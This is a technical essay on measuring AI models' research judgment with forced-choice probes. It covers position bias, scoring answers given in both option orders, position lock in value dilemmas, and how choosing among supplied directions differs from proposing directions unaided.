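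Suppose a probe has three papers. A model picks the keyed option in 5 of 6 pairs from paper P, 1 of 4 from paper Q and 2 of 2 from paper R, for a score of 8 out of 12, or 67%. If we resample whole papers with replacement, drawing P, P and R gives 12 out of 14, or 86%, while drawing P, Q and Q gives 7 out of 14, or 50%. This wide spread reflects how much the score depends on which papers the builder chose. With only 19 papers, the resulting interval tends to be somewhat too narrow, but it still represents the uncertainty better than an interval from resampling the pairs separately.

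In TASTE, each pair contains two proposals, so the groups overlap. An evaluator can resample the proposals and weight each pair by the number of times its first proposal was drawn multiplied by the number of times its second was drawn.

Baig and colleagues resample by motivating question to get intervals for the agreement between researchers. But they compare the models' scores with a chance range of about 50% ± 10 points, calculated as if the 92 pairs were independent. The 50 proposals can form at most 25 pairs with no proposal in common, and 25 independent pairs would give ±20 points. The true margin is probably between the two, so Fable 5's 60% is weaker evidence of skill than the published range implies.

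Fable 5 scored 62% under the prediction prompt on the 52 pairs that remain after removing the four most frequent proposals. This suggests that its result doesn't depend on a few proposals, but 62% is within the margin of about ±14 points around 50% for a sample that small.

### Remedies other than reordering

Some methods correct the answers, place the options according to a model's known bias, or change the model. Ok and colleagues split the uneven use of letters into two factors, which helps to compare these methods. The *flip rate* is the share of questions on which the model's pick changes with the order of the options. The *positional skew* is how unevenly the answers to those questions fall on the letters, measured as a standard deviation. If every option takes every place equally often, the unevenness of all the answers together is the flip rate times the positional skew, because the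 answers to questions with a stable pick land on each letter equally often.

Suppose a probe has 80 pairs and one model's pick depends on order in 20 of them. It answers A both times in 15 of those and B both times in 5. Its flip rate is 0.25 and its skew is also 0.25, so their product is 0.0625. A second model's pick depends on order in only 10 pairs, and it answers A both times in all 10. Its flip rate is 0.125 and its skew is 0.5, so the product is again 0.0625. Both models answer A 56.25% of the time, although the first model's pick depends on order in twice as many pairs.

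PriDe, a method by Zheng and colleagues, corrects for a model's preference for certain letters regardless of the options' content. It estimates this preference by reordering the options of a few questions, then divides each letter's probability by the estimate. If a model gives A 60% and B 40% but its estimated letter preference is 70% to 30%, the corrected values are 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 for A and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33 for B, so the answer changes from A to B.

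Ok and colleagues tested PriDe on 41 open-weight models and 12 benchmarks. They compared it with a method that presents the options in one order and in reverse, then multiplies the two probabilities each option receives. The table covers questions with at least three options.

| Remedy | Gap in accuracy between the best and worst letter for the correct answer | Model comparisons that reverse with the order | Change in accuracy | Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order |
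|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7 points | 15.4% | – | – |
| PriDe | 9.6 points | 15.4% | +0.5 points | +0.3 points |
| Order and reverse combined | 8.2 points | 10.6% | +2.8 points | +6.2 points |
| PriDe, then order and reverse combined | 5.3 points | 10.6% | +2.9 points | +6.6 points |

PriDe reduced the skew but left the flip rate almost unchanged, so about as many model comparisons reversed as before. Combining the two orders removed about a third of the order-dependent picks, but on many of those questions the resulting pick was wrong. In a research probe, a more stable pick could easily be mistaken for better judgment.

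PriDe also needs the probability of each letter, which providers of closed models often don't reveal and which is hard to interpret when a model reasons at length before answering. It usually estimates the preference from 5% of the questions, which would be only four pairs in a probe of 80. The table leaves out two-option questions, so the figures may not apply to pairs of research directions.

In SCOPE, Jeong and colleagues instead adjust where the correct answer appears. They send a model many prompts without any content, record which positions it picks, and then put the correct answer most often in the positions it picks least. They report more stable improvements than earlier methods gave. In a preliminary test, putting correct answers only in Claude 3 Haiku's least favored positions lowered its accuracy from 67.0% to 53.3%.

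That kind of placement can overcorrect. Suppose a model that guesses by position picks the first, second and third options 20%, 20% and 60% of the time, close to Qwen3 Max's picks in the three-option pilot. If the chance of putting the correct answer in each position is inversely proportional to these rates, the positions receive it 43%, 43% and 14% of the time. The model would then be right 0.2 × 0.43 + 0.2 × 0.43 + 0.6 × 0.14, or about 26% of the time. Rotation would give it exactly one third, the same as any other guesser. Under inverse placement, the score for guessing depends on the model's bias, which makes scores harder to compare between models. A model's bias on empty prompts may also differ from its bias on real directions, since the quality of the options can change which position it favors.

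Researchers can also train a model on reordered options to give the same answer each time. Published versions use reinforcement learning, light fine-tuning, or a small model that learns from a larger one's corrected answers. All require access to the model's weights or a training service. They also change the model, so a probe would measure the retrained version rather than the one people use. Training for consistency doesn't by itself teach a model which research direction is better, and it could make a poor choice more stable, as combining the two orders often did.

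## Scoring answers collected in more than one order

An evaluator who shows every pair in both orders gets two answers per question and has to combine them into one score. The rule for combining them affects a model's score and can change which of two models ranks higher.

### Three ways to count the same answers

A model that sees a pair in both orders can pick the keyed option twice, pick the distractor twice, or change its pick with the order. The three-way count gives the share of pairs with each outcome: *b* (keyed option in both orders), *d* (distractor in both) and *c* (changed). The both-orders score is *b*. The mean-order score is the share of individual answers that match the keyed option.

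A pair contributes two keyed answers if the model picked the keyed option both times, one if the pick changed, and none if it picked the distractor both times. Since each pair has two answers,

mean-order score = (2*b* + *c*)/2 = *b* + *c*/2.

The three shares add up to 1, so the mean-order score also equals 1/2 + (*b* − *d*)/2. It is above 50% only when the model picked the keyed option twice on more pairs than it picked the distractor twice.

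Trehan and Chopra publish the three-way count for the future-direction probe. The last column below follows from the formula.

| Model | Keyed in both | Changed with order | Distractor in both | Mean-order score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 13.8% | 23.8% | 69.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 12.5% | 30.0% | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 18.8% | 26.2% | 64.4% |
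| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 28.7% | 21.2% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 26.2% | 23.8% | 63.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 50.0% | 13.8% | 36.2% | 56.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 20.0% | 35.0% | 55.0% |
| Guessing | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The guessing row assumes that the model tosses a fresh coin for every prompt. Other ways of ignoring the content give different results.

| How the model answers | Keyed in both | Changed with order | Distractor in both | Mean-order score |
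|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh coin for every prompt | 25% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| First option 70% of the time | 21% | 58% | 21% | 50% |
| Always the same position | 0% | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| One coin per pair, same pick in both orders | 50% | 0% | 50% | 50% |

The mean-order score is 50% in every row, while the both-orders score runs from 0% to 50%, so a both-orders score above 25% shows some consistency but not a tendency to agree with the key. All eight models in the future-direction probe exceed 25%. Llama 4 Maverick picked the authors' direction in both orders on 36 pairs and the distractor in both orders on 28. A model with firm preferences unrelated to the authors' would produce a split at least that uneven about 38% of the time. The figure is about 23% for GPT-OSS 120B, which split 40 to 29, and about 1% or less for each of the other six models. These estimates don't account for several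 pairs coming from the same paper.

A low both-orders score is also ambiguous. The fourteen models averaged 21.0% on the Taste-Bench forks that only further work could settle. They may have often preferred the losing direction, or they may have leaned toward one position, since a model that picks the first option 70% of the time regardless of content also scores 21%. The three-way count would distinguish these two explanations.

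### Why 59.7% on Taste-Bench is not 60% on TASTE

GPT-5.6 Sol's 59.7% on Taste-Bench is a both-orders score. Fable 5's 60% on TASTE comes from a different rule. Baig and colleagues average the four probabilities that the model states for each pair (in both orders, with the motivating question shown and hidden). They give credit if the average favors the keyed proposal, or half credit if it is exactly 0.5. This differs slightly from the mean-order score.

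Under this rule, the strength of the model's preference affects the score. Suppose a model gives the keyed proposal a 90% chance when it comes first and 30% when it comes second, and the motivating question makes no difference. The average is 60%, so the pair gets full credit on TASTE. It would add half a point to a mean-order score and nothing to a both-orders score. If the two probabilities were 60% and 20%, the model would make the same picks, but the average would be 40% and the pair would get no credit on TASTE.

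Under the formula, a model with a both-orders score of 59.7% has a mean-order score of at least 59.7%, if it always picked the same answer in both orders, and at most 79.9%, if it never got a question wrong in both orders. A model with a mean-order score of 60% can have a both-orders score anywhere from 20% to 60%.

The Taste-Bench result is also further above what a model could score without judgment. It is 34.7 points above the 25% expected from coin tosses, while the TASTE result is 10 points above the 50% expected from guessing. The Taste-Bench result even exceeds the 50% that a model with firm but arbitrary preferences would get. GPT-5.6 Sol's margins of about ±5 points on the engineering forks and ±9 on the research forks are small compared with the 34.7-point lead, whereas Fable 5's result is only just above guessing. These results don't show which model has the better judgment, because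 the questions and answer keys also differ.

The two probes also treat missing answers differently. Pan and colleagues count them as wrong. When Fable 5 refused, Baig and colleagues used its answer to the same pair in the other order. If that was missing too, they used its answer at a lower reasoning effort, and finally an answer from Opus 4.8. This affected 9 of 184 combinations of pair and prompt version. When the answer from the other order is reused, a bias toward one position no longer cancels out. The effect on the score is probably small with so few cases, but a test that filled many refusals this way would lose much of the benefit of showing both orders.

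### A ranking that depends on the rule

In the future-direction probe, GPT-5.2 Pro beats Claude Haiku 4.5 on the both-orders score (57.5% to 50.0%) but trails it slightly on the mean (63.8% to 64.4%). GPT-5.2 Pro changed its pick on only 10 pairs, compared with 23 for Claude Haiku 4.5, but it picked the distractor in both orders more often (24 pairs against 17). The both-orders score counts only pairs where a model picks the authors' direction both times, so it doesn't distinguish changed picks from firm disagreement with the authors.

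Neither gap is good evidence that one model is better. The means differ by one answer out of 160. On the both-orders score, only GPT-5.2 Pro agreed with the authors on 13 pairs and only Claude Haiku 4.5 did on 7, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 26% of the time. The reversal matters because the scoring rule alone would have decided which model a published ranking placed higher.

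Models can also tie on the both-orders score but differ on the mean-order score. Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 Max and GPT-OSS 120B all have a both-orders score of 50.0%, but their mean-order scores are 64.4%, 63.1% and 56.9%. GPT-OSS 120B firmly disagreed with the authors on 29 pairs, while the other two models were more often undecided.

The scoring rule matters even more when models are compared with people. In Trehan and Chopra's pilot, people saw each pair only once and chose the authors' direction 61.1% of the time. This figure should be compared with the models' mean-order scores, because a person who answers once cannot fail by changing their pick. Six of the eight models have mean-order scores above 61.1%. Six of the eight also have both-orders scores below it, so using those scores would make most models seem to agree with the authors less than people do. Even the mean-order comparison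 is rough, because the pilot covered only part of the probe, and Trehan and Chopra don't compare people and models directly.

### A trained model that judged better but depended on order as much

Pan and colleagues tried to train a model to make better choices on Taste-Bench. A copy of Qwen3.6-27B that had been told which direction was better wrote out its reasoning, and the model under training learned to produce the same reasoning without that information. They split the 390 engineering forks into two halves with no tasks in common, trained on one half and tested on the other, then swapped them. In a separate test, they had the trained model advise an agent as it worked.

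Doubling the difference between the reported mean-order and both-orders scores gives the share of questions that the model got right in only one order.

| Result on questions from unseen tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right in both orders | 30.0% | 47.9% |
| Right in one order only | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Wrong in both orders | 44.6% | 23.1% |
| Mean-order score | 42.7% | 62.4% |

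Nearly all of the improvement came from questions the model had been getting wrong in both orders. The share it got right in only one order rose from 25.4% to 29.0%, a change small enough to be noise on 390 questions. Training therefore improved the model's choices without making them less dependent on order. Both shares may slightly overstate order dependence, because the calculation can't distinguish a changed pick from an unreadable response.

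Before training, the model's both-orders score of 30.0% was slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but its mean-order score of 42.7% was clearly below the 50% expected. The mean gives the truer picture here, because the untrained model chose the losing direction in both orders on about 174 questions and the better one in both orders on about 117. Its preferences were fairly firm and more often wrong than right, which makes sense for a test in which many losing options are the ones that a capable agent chose at first.

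Pan and colleagues also report that, on the questions used for training, the share of correct answers in a single order rose from 48.6% to 92.9%. The comparable single-order score on unseen tasks is 62.4%. Comparing 92.9% with the both-orders score of 47.9% would exaggerate the drop.

### How a pull toward one position hides a preference

A simple mathematical model shows why averaging choices over two orders can understate a preference. It uses log-odds, defined as ln(p/(1 − p)) for an event with probability p. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 62% has about 0.5, and 82% has about 1.5.

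Let *v* be how strongly a model prefers the keyed option on its merits and *p* how strongly it favors whichever option comes first. The log-odds of picking the keyed option are *v* + *p* when it comes first and *v* − *p* when it comes second. Huang's formula for the bias of a yes-or-no format has the same form. In the table, *v* stays at 0.5 and only *p* changes.

| Pull (*p*) | Picks keyed option when first | Picks keyed option when second | Mean of the two | Keyed in both | Distractor in both | Changed |
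|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 62% | 62% | 39% | 14% | 47% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 43% | 61% | 33% | 12% | 54% |
| 3 | 97% | 8% | 52% | 7% | 3% | 90% |

The preference is the same in all three rows. A moderate pull hardly affects the mean, but a strong one lowers it from 62% to 52%, which looks like indifference, and lowers the both-orders score from 39% to 7%. To distinguish the mean from 50% in 80% of attempts at the usual 5% significance level, an evaluator needs about 60 runs per order with no pull, about 70 with a pull of 0.8, and about 360 with a pull of 3.

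Averaging the log-odds instead of the choices recovers the preference *v* exactly, because (*v* + *p*) + (*v* − *p*) = 2*v* and the pull *p* cancels. When *v* = 0.5, the log-odds are 1.3 and −0.3 for *p* = 0.8, and 3.5 and −2.5 for *p* = 3. Both pairs average 0.5.

The three-way count gives the same information. The odds of picking the keyed option are e^(*v* + *p*) when it is first and e^(*v* − *p*) when it is second. Their product, e^(2*v*), is the ratio of *keyed in both* to *distractor in both*, and it doesn't depend on *p*. In all three rows of the table, the model picks the keyed option in both orders about 2.7 times as often as it picks the distractor in both (using unrounded shares). This relation is exact for many runs of one question, but only a rough guide across a probe whose questions differ in difficulty.

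This method requires the probability of each pick, either from repeated runs or from the model's own statement, but most research probes collect one answer per order. Repeated runs can also fail to give a usable number. With a pull of 3, there is about a 55% chance that all of 20 runs pick the keyed option when it stands first, and the log-odds of 20 out of 20 are infinite. The standard remedy is to add half an answer to each count, so that 20 against 0 becomes 20.5 against 0.5. The method also assumes that the pull is equally strong whichever option comes first. If a strong option gains more from coming first than a weak one does, part of that difference is counted in *v*.

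TASTE's scoring rule works well under this model even though it averages probabilities rather than log-odds. Whenever *v* is above zero, the average of the two probabilities is above 50%, however strong the pull. The pull can bring the average close to 50% but not below it, and the verdict depends only on which side of 50% the average is on. A constant pull alone should therefore not lower a model's TASTE score, so the lower scores of order-sensitive models probably have another cause.

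### Position lock can look like neutrality

In the extreme case, called *position lock*, a model returns the same answer letter whichever option it labels. Averaged over both orders, a locked model picks each option half the time, just as a model with no preference would. Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, examined how often this leads to a wrong conclusion. They wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean about values rather than research, such as consistency against mercy or confidentiality against care. Most were about the workplace, and no rule settled the choice. Nine models answered each dilemma 40 times with a single letter, 20 times in each order.

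Value dilemmas have no answer key, so studies that use them often measure how firmly a model chooses. For each dilemma, Won and colleagues take the share of the 40 answers that favor one designated side, subtract 0.5, drop the sign and double the result. Their concentration index is the average of these values over the 18 dilemmas. It is 1 for a model that always chooses the same side of each dilemma and 0 for a model that splits every dilemma evenly.

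On a dilemma between fairness and greater total benefit, Fable 5 chose the same side in 93% of its answers, for a concentration of 0.86. Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 runs of each order. B stood for the opposite side in the second order, so each side received exactly half of the model's answers, and its concentration was 0. Someone who saw only that score would wrongly conclude that Claude Opus 4.8 was perfectly balanced between the two sides.

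To detect this, Won and colleagues count a dilemma as locked if the model picks the same letter most often in both orders. An exact 10–10 split in either order doesn't count. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Claude Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 9. These three models also had the lowest concentration (0.06, 0.34 and 0.48). The other six had concentrations between 0.77 and 0.95 and were locked on at most 4 dilemmas.

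Across the nine models, the correlation between the locked share and the index is −0.986. Won and colleagues acknowledge that this is less impressive than it looks. A fully locked dilemma adds nothing to the index, so the index can hardly exceed the share of dilemmas that are not locked. The two measures would therefore move in opposite directions in almost any sample.

### What happened when access changed

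The better evidence comes from asking the same models again in other ways. In the original test, Anthropic's models ran through a subscription command-line program. Won and colleagues then sent the same questions directly through Anthropic's API, and finally sent them again with reasoning allowed at maximum effort.

| Model and measure | Subscription program | Direct access | Direct access, reasoning allowed |
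|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, locked share | 0.61 | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, concentration | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, locked share | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, concentration | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash returns no answer without room to reason, so it has no middle reading. When reasoning was allowed, its locked share fell from 1.00 to 0.22 and its concentration rose from 0.06 to 0.63.

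Won and colleagues describe the three settings as allowing progressively more reasoning, but reasoning was off in both of the first two for Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. The first drop in their locked shares therefore came from the change of program, as did the whole rise in concentration. The program's hidden instructions to the model may be part of the cause. When Won and colleagues added typical agent instructions to direct access, the share of answers favoring each side moved by an average of 0.17 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 5. The added instructions didn't reproduce the answers from the subscription program, so the exact cause remains unknown.

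The second drop for Claude Opus 4.8, from 0.39 to 0.22, is a difference of three dilemmas. Even at maximum effort, the model reasoned on only 127 of 720 prompts, and never on nine of the 18 dilemmas, so it is hard to judge how much reasoning contributed. Won and colleagues also raised the effort setting of a later model, Claude Opus 5, in an English version of the test and found no change in lock, but the model was locked on at most one dilemma at any setting, so there was little room for a decrease.

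Two evaluators can test the same model on the same pairs in a research probe and find different amounts of order dependence because they accessed the model through different software.

### How much lock to expect by chance

A model that is truly indifferent will sometimes have the same most frequent letter in both orders. Suppose it picks A or B with equal probability every time. Over 20 runs, the chance of an exact 10–10 split is 17.6%, which leaves 41.2% for a majority of A and 41.2% for a majority of B. The chance that both orders have the same majority is

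2 × 0.412² = 0.339.

An indifferent model would therefore count as locked on about 6 of the 18 dilemmas. Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 11, which is unlikely to be chance (probability about 1.7%), and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was locked on all 18, which is certainly not chance. Claude Sonnet 5 was locked on 9, which could be chance (about 12%), and Won and colleagues call that case undetermined. With direct access, Claude Opus 4.8 was locked on 7, close to the 6 or so expected from indifference, so that result no longer establishes a lock but doesn't rule one out.

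The expected share depends on the number of runs because of the rule about ties. With one run per order, it is 50%, the guessing level for changed picks in the three-way count. It is 12.5% with two runs, 19.5% with four, and 50% with any odd number, since ties can't occur. An evaluator who used 20 runs would compare the locked share with 33.9%, but with 21 runs the comparison would be with 50%. Anyone who reports this measure should therefore calculate the chance level for their own number of runs.

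The majority rule also puts very different cases in the same category. A model with *v* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.8 picks the first option 79% of the time in one order and 57% in the other, so its most frequent letter will usually be the same in both and the question will count as locked. Yet it picks its preferred option 61% of the time overall. Claude Opus 4.8's eleven locked dilemmas have an average concentration of 0.17, which suggests that it has a preference of this kind on some of them. Won and colleagues call a position-locked reading invalid. That is fair for a model that answers B forty times out of forty, but answers to a partly locked question still show a weakened preference, and comparing the log-odds in the two orders would recover some of it.

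Claude Opus 4.8's concentration was 0.62 on its seven unlocked dilemmas, those where its answers followed the content, and Claude Sonnet 5's was 0.87 on its nine. Won and colleagues recommend reporting this figure but warn that it can't replace the overall index. A dilemma counts as unlocked partly because the model had a strong preference on it, so the figure will overstate how firmly the model chooses in general.

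### Limits of the lock study

Won and colleagues wrote the 18 dilemmas themselves and didn't validate them as a measure of values. They claim only that the low readings were uninterpretable, not that a model's answers with reasoning are its true values. The nine models are a convenience sample, with four from one company. Translating the dilemmas into English moved the share of answers favoring each side by about 0.2 on average and raised Claude Opus 4.8's concentration from 0.66 to 0.82.

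An early version of Won and colleagues' software made one dilemma look locked when it was not. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of its 40 answers to that dilemma, but the program counted any A or B in the text as a choice. The false lock disappeared when they accepted only responses that began with an option letter. The number of refusals can also depend on the software, since Claude Opus 4.8 refused 10.3% of prompts under direct access but none through the subscription program.

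Lock is easier to notice in research probes because they have an answer key, and a fully locked model gets a both-orders score of 0%. Evaluators can miss it if they use only the mean-order score, or if they take a pick rate near 50% over many runs as a sign that a model considers two directions equally good.

### A reporting rule

Won and colleagues recommend reporting the locked share alongside any measure of how firmly a model chooses. They also recommend treating a low concentration as uninterpretable until the evaluator has ruled out lock to within a tolerance set in advance. For a forced-choice research probe, the following would serve the same purpose.

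1. Publish the three-way count for each model as numbers of questions, with refusals and unreadable answers listed separately.
2. Give both the both-orders score and the mean-order score, each with its guessing level. Use the both-orders score for claims about picks that hold in either order, and the mean-order score for comparisons with people who saw each question once.
3. Test whether the model agrees with the key by comparing the pairs with the keyed option in both orders against the pairs with the distractor in both orders, not by comparing the both-orders score with 25%.
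4. Divide the changed picks into those where the model answered A twice and those where it answered B twice.
5. If there are repeated runs, publish the pick rate in each order, so that readers can average the log-odds, and compare any locked share with the chance level for that number of runs.
6. Name the software, the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model) and the reasoning setting, and state how often the model actually reasoned.

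For GPT-5.2 Pro on the future-direction probe, the basic entry would list 46 pairs where the model chose the keyed answer in both orders, 24 where it chose the distractor in both, and 10 where its choice changed with the order. The both-orders score would be 57.5% (25% by guessing) and the mean-order score 63.8% (50% by guessing). How the 10 changed pairs split between A and B answers is unknown, but even if all 10 were the same letter, the pull toward that letter would have decided only an eighth of the 80 questions.

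## Choosing among offered directions versus proposing them unaided

A forced-choice probe gives the model a list of directions that someone else thought of. A researcher at the same point in a project has no such list, and neither does a model running a project by itself. A model could therefore do well on a probe and still pursue poor directions on its own.

### What a list of options adds

A list of options helps the model by including a direction it might never have proposed and excluding all others, so the model doesn't have to reject an appealing but worse idea of its own. The list also hints that at least one option is good, since few people would write a question with two bad options.

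In Trehan and Chopra's biomedical question, for example, a model that saw only the goal and the findings might never think of giving the agents citation tools. Once it sees option A, it only has to decide whether better tools sound more useful than human oversight. It could also reach the keyed answer by rejecting oversight, without having a view on the tools. The options help the model in these ways even if their wording doesn't hint at the answer.

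### Finding a good direction and then picking it

An *unaided proposal* is a next direction that a model names before it sees any options. To succeed unaided, a model has to think of a good direction and then pick it over its other ideas. Suppose it thinks of a good direction on 30% of projects and picks it on 70% of those. It then succeeds on 0.3 × 0.7 = 21% of projects. The model would score 70% on a probe that always supplies the good direction.

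This calculation assumes that picking is equally hard in both settings, which is doubtful for at least three reasons.

- **Length of the list.** A score of 70% on pairs could mean that the model recognizes the better direction 40% of the time and otherwise tosses a coin (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). If it had to guess among five ideas of its own, it would pick the good one only 52% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.2), and unaided success would fall to about 16%.
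- **Quality of the rivals.** Probe builders look for distractors that are plausible. A model's weaker ideas may be easier to dismiss than these, or harder, because the model found each of them appealing enough to propose.
- **Understanding of the project.** A model that thinks of the good direction probably understands the project, so it may also pick better there. If it picks correctly on 90% of the projects where it found the good direction and on 61% of the others, the probe still reports 70%, but unaided success is 27%.

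In every version, unaided success can't exceed 30%, because a model can't pick a direction it hasn't thought of. A probe score gives no information about this ceiling.

Some research agents already propose and choose ideas in separate steps. Choi, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *AIM*, describe a system that keeps a growing pool of its own ideas, groups them by theme, ranks them and sends only a few to be built and tested. They point out that proposing an idea takes few resources compared with testing it. Such an agent can make up for weak ideas by proposing many. If each idea independently had a 5% chance of being good, ten ideas would include a good one 40% of the time and thirty ideas 79% of the time. Choosing well would then be harder than proposing a good idea, and a forced-choice probe would measure the more valuable skill. But ideas from one model are not independent, so thirty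 of them may be much less likely to include a good one than this calculation implies.

### Seen, tested, picked

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) records where agents fail when searching for a concept inside a language model. Its tasks use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into many "features", each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. The agent has to find the one feature, out of 131,072, that best represents a concept such as Portuguese writing. It writes test sentences, uses the tool to see which features respond most strongly, measures any candidates it wants to compare and submits one. The benchmark compares the submission with a reference feature chosen by experts. The agent may come across this feature but can't tell that it is the reference.

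Each of ten agents made 60 attempts, three on each of 20 tasks. The table shows what happened to the experts' feature in the attempts by two of the agents. The last row is 60 minus the sum of the other rows.

| Outcome for the experts' feature | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent picked it | 25 | 24 |
| Agent tested it and picked another | 27 | 9 |
| Agent saw it but didn't test or pick it | 5 | 21 |
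| Agent never came across it | 3 | 6 |

Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 picked the experts' feature about equally often, but they usually failed to pick it for different reasons. Both came across it in nearly every attempt (95% and 90%) and picked it in 44% of the attempts in which they saw it. When Claude Opus 5 failed, it had usually measured the feature and preferred another, while Claude Sonnet 5 had usually not examined it. Claude Opus 5 tested about 80 candidates per attempt on average, and Claude Sonnet 5 tested about 14.

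A forced choice between the experts' feature and a rival would make Claude Sonnet 5 consider both, which would remove its main way of failing. It would probably help Claude Opus 5 less, so the same probe could overstate Sonnet 5's unaided ability much more than Opus 5's.

Rejecting the experts' feature is not always a mistake. On the Portuguese task, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted a different feature that was slightly better than the experts' at making the model write Portuguese (88.75 against 85.00 out of 100), but responded much more weakly to Portuguese text. Claude Opus 5's choice on the same task was clearly wrong, because its feature responded more to an English control sentence (4.50) than to a Portuguese one (3.81).

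These agents also had help finding candidates, which the tool listed from a fixed dictionary. The 90% and 95% figures therefore show how well agents search, and are poor evidence of how often a model would think of a good research direction with nothing to search.

### What models propose on their own

Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, compared ideas that language models proposed unaided with those in published research. They collected 11,683 papers from three machine-learning conferences and the journal *Nature Communications*. For each paper, a language model extracted the main idea and identified four to eight earlier studies that the idea appeared to build on. Nine models then read the titles and abstracts of those studies, and each proposed a new idea. GPT-5.4-mini sorted both the human and the model ideas into seven kinds of motivation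 and seven kinds of method.

| Measure | Human ideas | Model ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation is to connect separate literatures, methods or evidence | 12.1% | 47.1–64.2% |
| Main method is to combine or unify existing approaches | 5.1% | 22.5–38.7% |
| Evenness across the seven motivations (1 is perfectly even) | 0.926 | 0.550–0.758 |
| Evenness across the seven methods | 0.920 | 0.723–0.879 |
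| Central step is "integrate" (two models only) | 2.35% | 34.2% |
| Central step is "replace" (two models only) | 9.13% | 0.92% |

Reasoning before answering didn't broaden the models' ideas. It raised the share of ideas that aimed to connect separate work from 49.7% to 71.1% for Qwen3-8B and from 52.2% to 59.1% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Giving the models summaries of the full papers instead of abstracts also moved both slightly further from the human pattern.

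Figures from Chen and colleagues put a rough limit on how often a model's proposal could match the human one. They report the share of a model's ideas that would need a different label for its distribution to match the human distribution. For motivations, this is 34.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the closest model, and 52.1% for GPT-OSS 120B, the furthest. A single proposal from Gemini 3.1 Pro can therefore share the human idea's motivation label on at most 65% of the papers, and one from GPT-OSS 120B on at most 48%. There are only seven broad labels, and two ideas with the same label can still propose very different directions, so true matches must be rarer.

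Using several models may not help much either. Ideas that Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposed for the same paper were closer in meaning to each other (a similarity score of 0.83) than to the human ideas (0.72 and 0.78).

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Their prompt asked for gaps across several papers, which encourages proposals that connect those papers. The prompt for the human ideas asked how each paper departed from earlier work, which encourages descriptions of something new. Chen and colleagues tried other wordings of the models' prompt and the preference for connecting papers remained, but they don't report doing the same for the human prompt. The human ideas had also survived months of work and peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts. I expect a fairer comparison would shrink the fourfold gap but probably not close it.

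These results suggest that supplied options help more with some types of direction than others, though they don't show that the models' ideas are worse. These models rarely propose replacing a weak component, so the list may help a model more when it picks a keyed option of that type than when it picks an option combining two methods.

Gong, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories*, tested proposals for single steps within a project. They reconstructed 13,271 research decisions from the code histories of 599 papers at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite read the first one, two or three decisions of a project and proposed the next one. GPT-5.6 Sol then scored the proposal from 0 to 4 for similarity to what the researchers did.

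The model's unaided proposals scored between 1.26 and 1.45 on average, depending on how many earlier decisions it saw. This is about halfway between the same judge's average scores for deliberately unrelated decisions (0.10) and for decisions designed to be close to the right one but different (2.39). Written advice that Claude Opus 5 had distilled from 19 other projects raised the scores to between 1.56 and 1.70. Advice distilled from the final papers alone did less well on average, so the record of intermediate decisions seems to contain useful information that the finished papers leave out.

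A high similarity score doesn't mean that a proposal is good. The researchers later abandoned or replaced 23.6% of the recorded decisions, and a model gets full marks for predicting those too. In unclear cases, the distilled advice is to predict a small extension or replacement of whatever the last decision changed, because that is the most common next step. A cautious model could score well this way without original ideas.

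The records behind Taste-Bench also contain evidence about unaided proposals. In 159 of the 172 forks that Pan and colleagues drew from parallel attempts, the same model produced both runs, so that model can evidently find the better direction at least some of the time. Researchers could measure how often it does so by counting over many attempts, without having to write options.

### Advice that both names and chooses

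Pan and colleagues also tested whether better choices help an agent finish its work. The agent, a copy of Qwen3.6-27B, attempted 41 software tasks that the trained model had never seen. Before each run, they added a note to the task description for each fork they had found in earlier runs on that task. Each note described the situation, the direction to avoid and the direction to take.

| Advice | Success rate |
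|---|---|
| None | 14.6% |
| From the trained model | 33.7% |
| Always correct | 39.0% |

Correct advice raised success from 6 tasks to 16, and the trained model's advice achieved 78% of that gain. This is evidence that decisions at these forks affect results, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing well, because every note also listed both directions and marked where the agent would have to decide. An agent working alone would have neither piece of information, and the notes exist only because other agents had already attempted the same tasks.

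Wrong advice may also have helped by alerting the agent to the decision, but the results don't show whether it did. If correct notes gave the full benefit and wrong notes did nothing, advice from a model that is right on 62.4% of single answers should raise success to about 30%. The observed rate was 33.7%, a difference of less than two tasks.

Two more conditions would separate the benefit of being given directions from the benefit of being told which to choose. In one, the notes would list both directions without recommending either, and in the other, they would always recommend the worse one. If success rose to 30% with the unranked notes, most of the benefit would come from having the directions. If it stayed near 15%, the benefit would come from the recommendation. A further condition could replace the better direction with the agent's own unaided proposal, and the tests that come with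 each software task would show whether that proposal worked.

### What lists do to people

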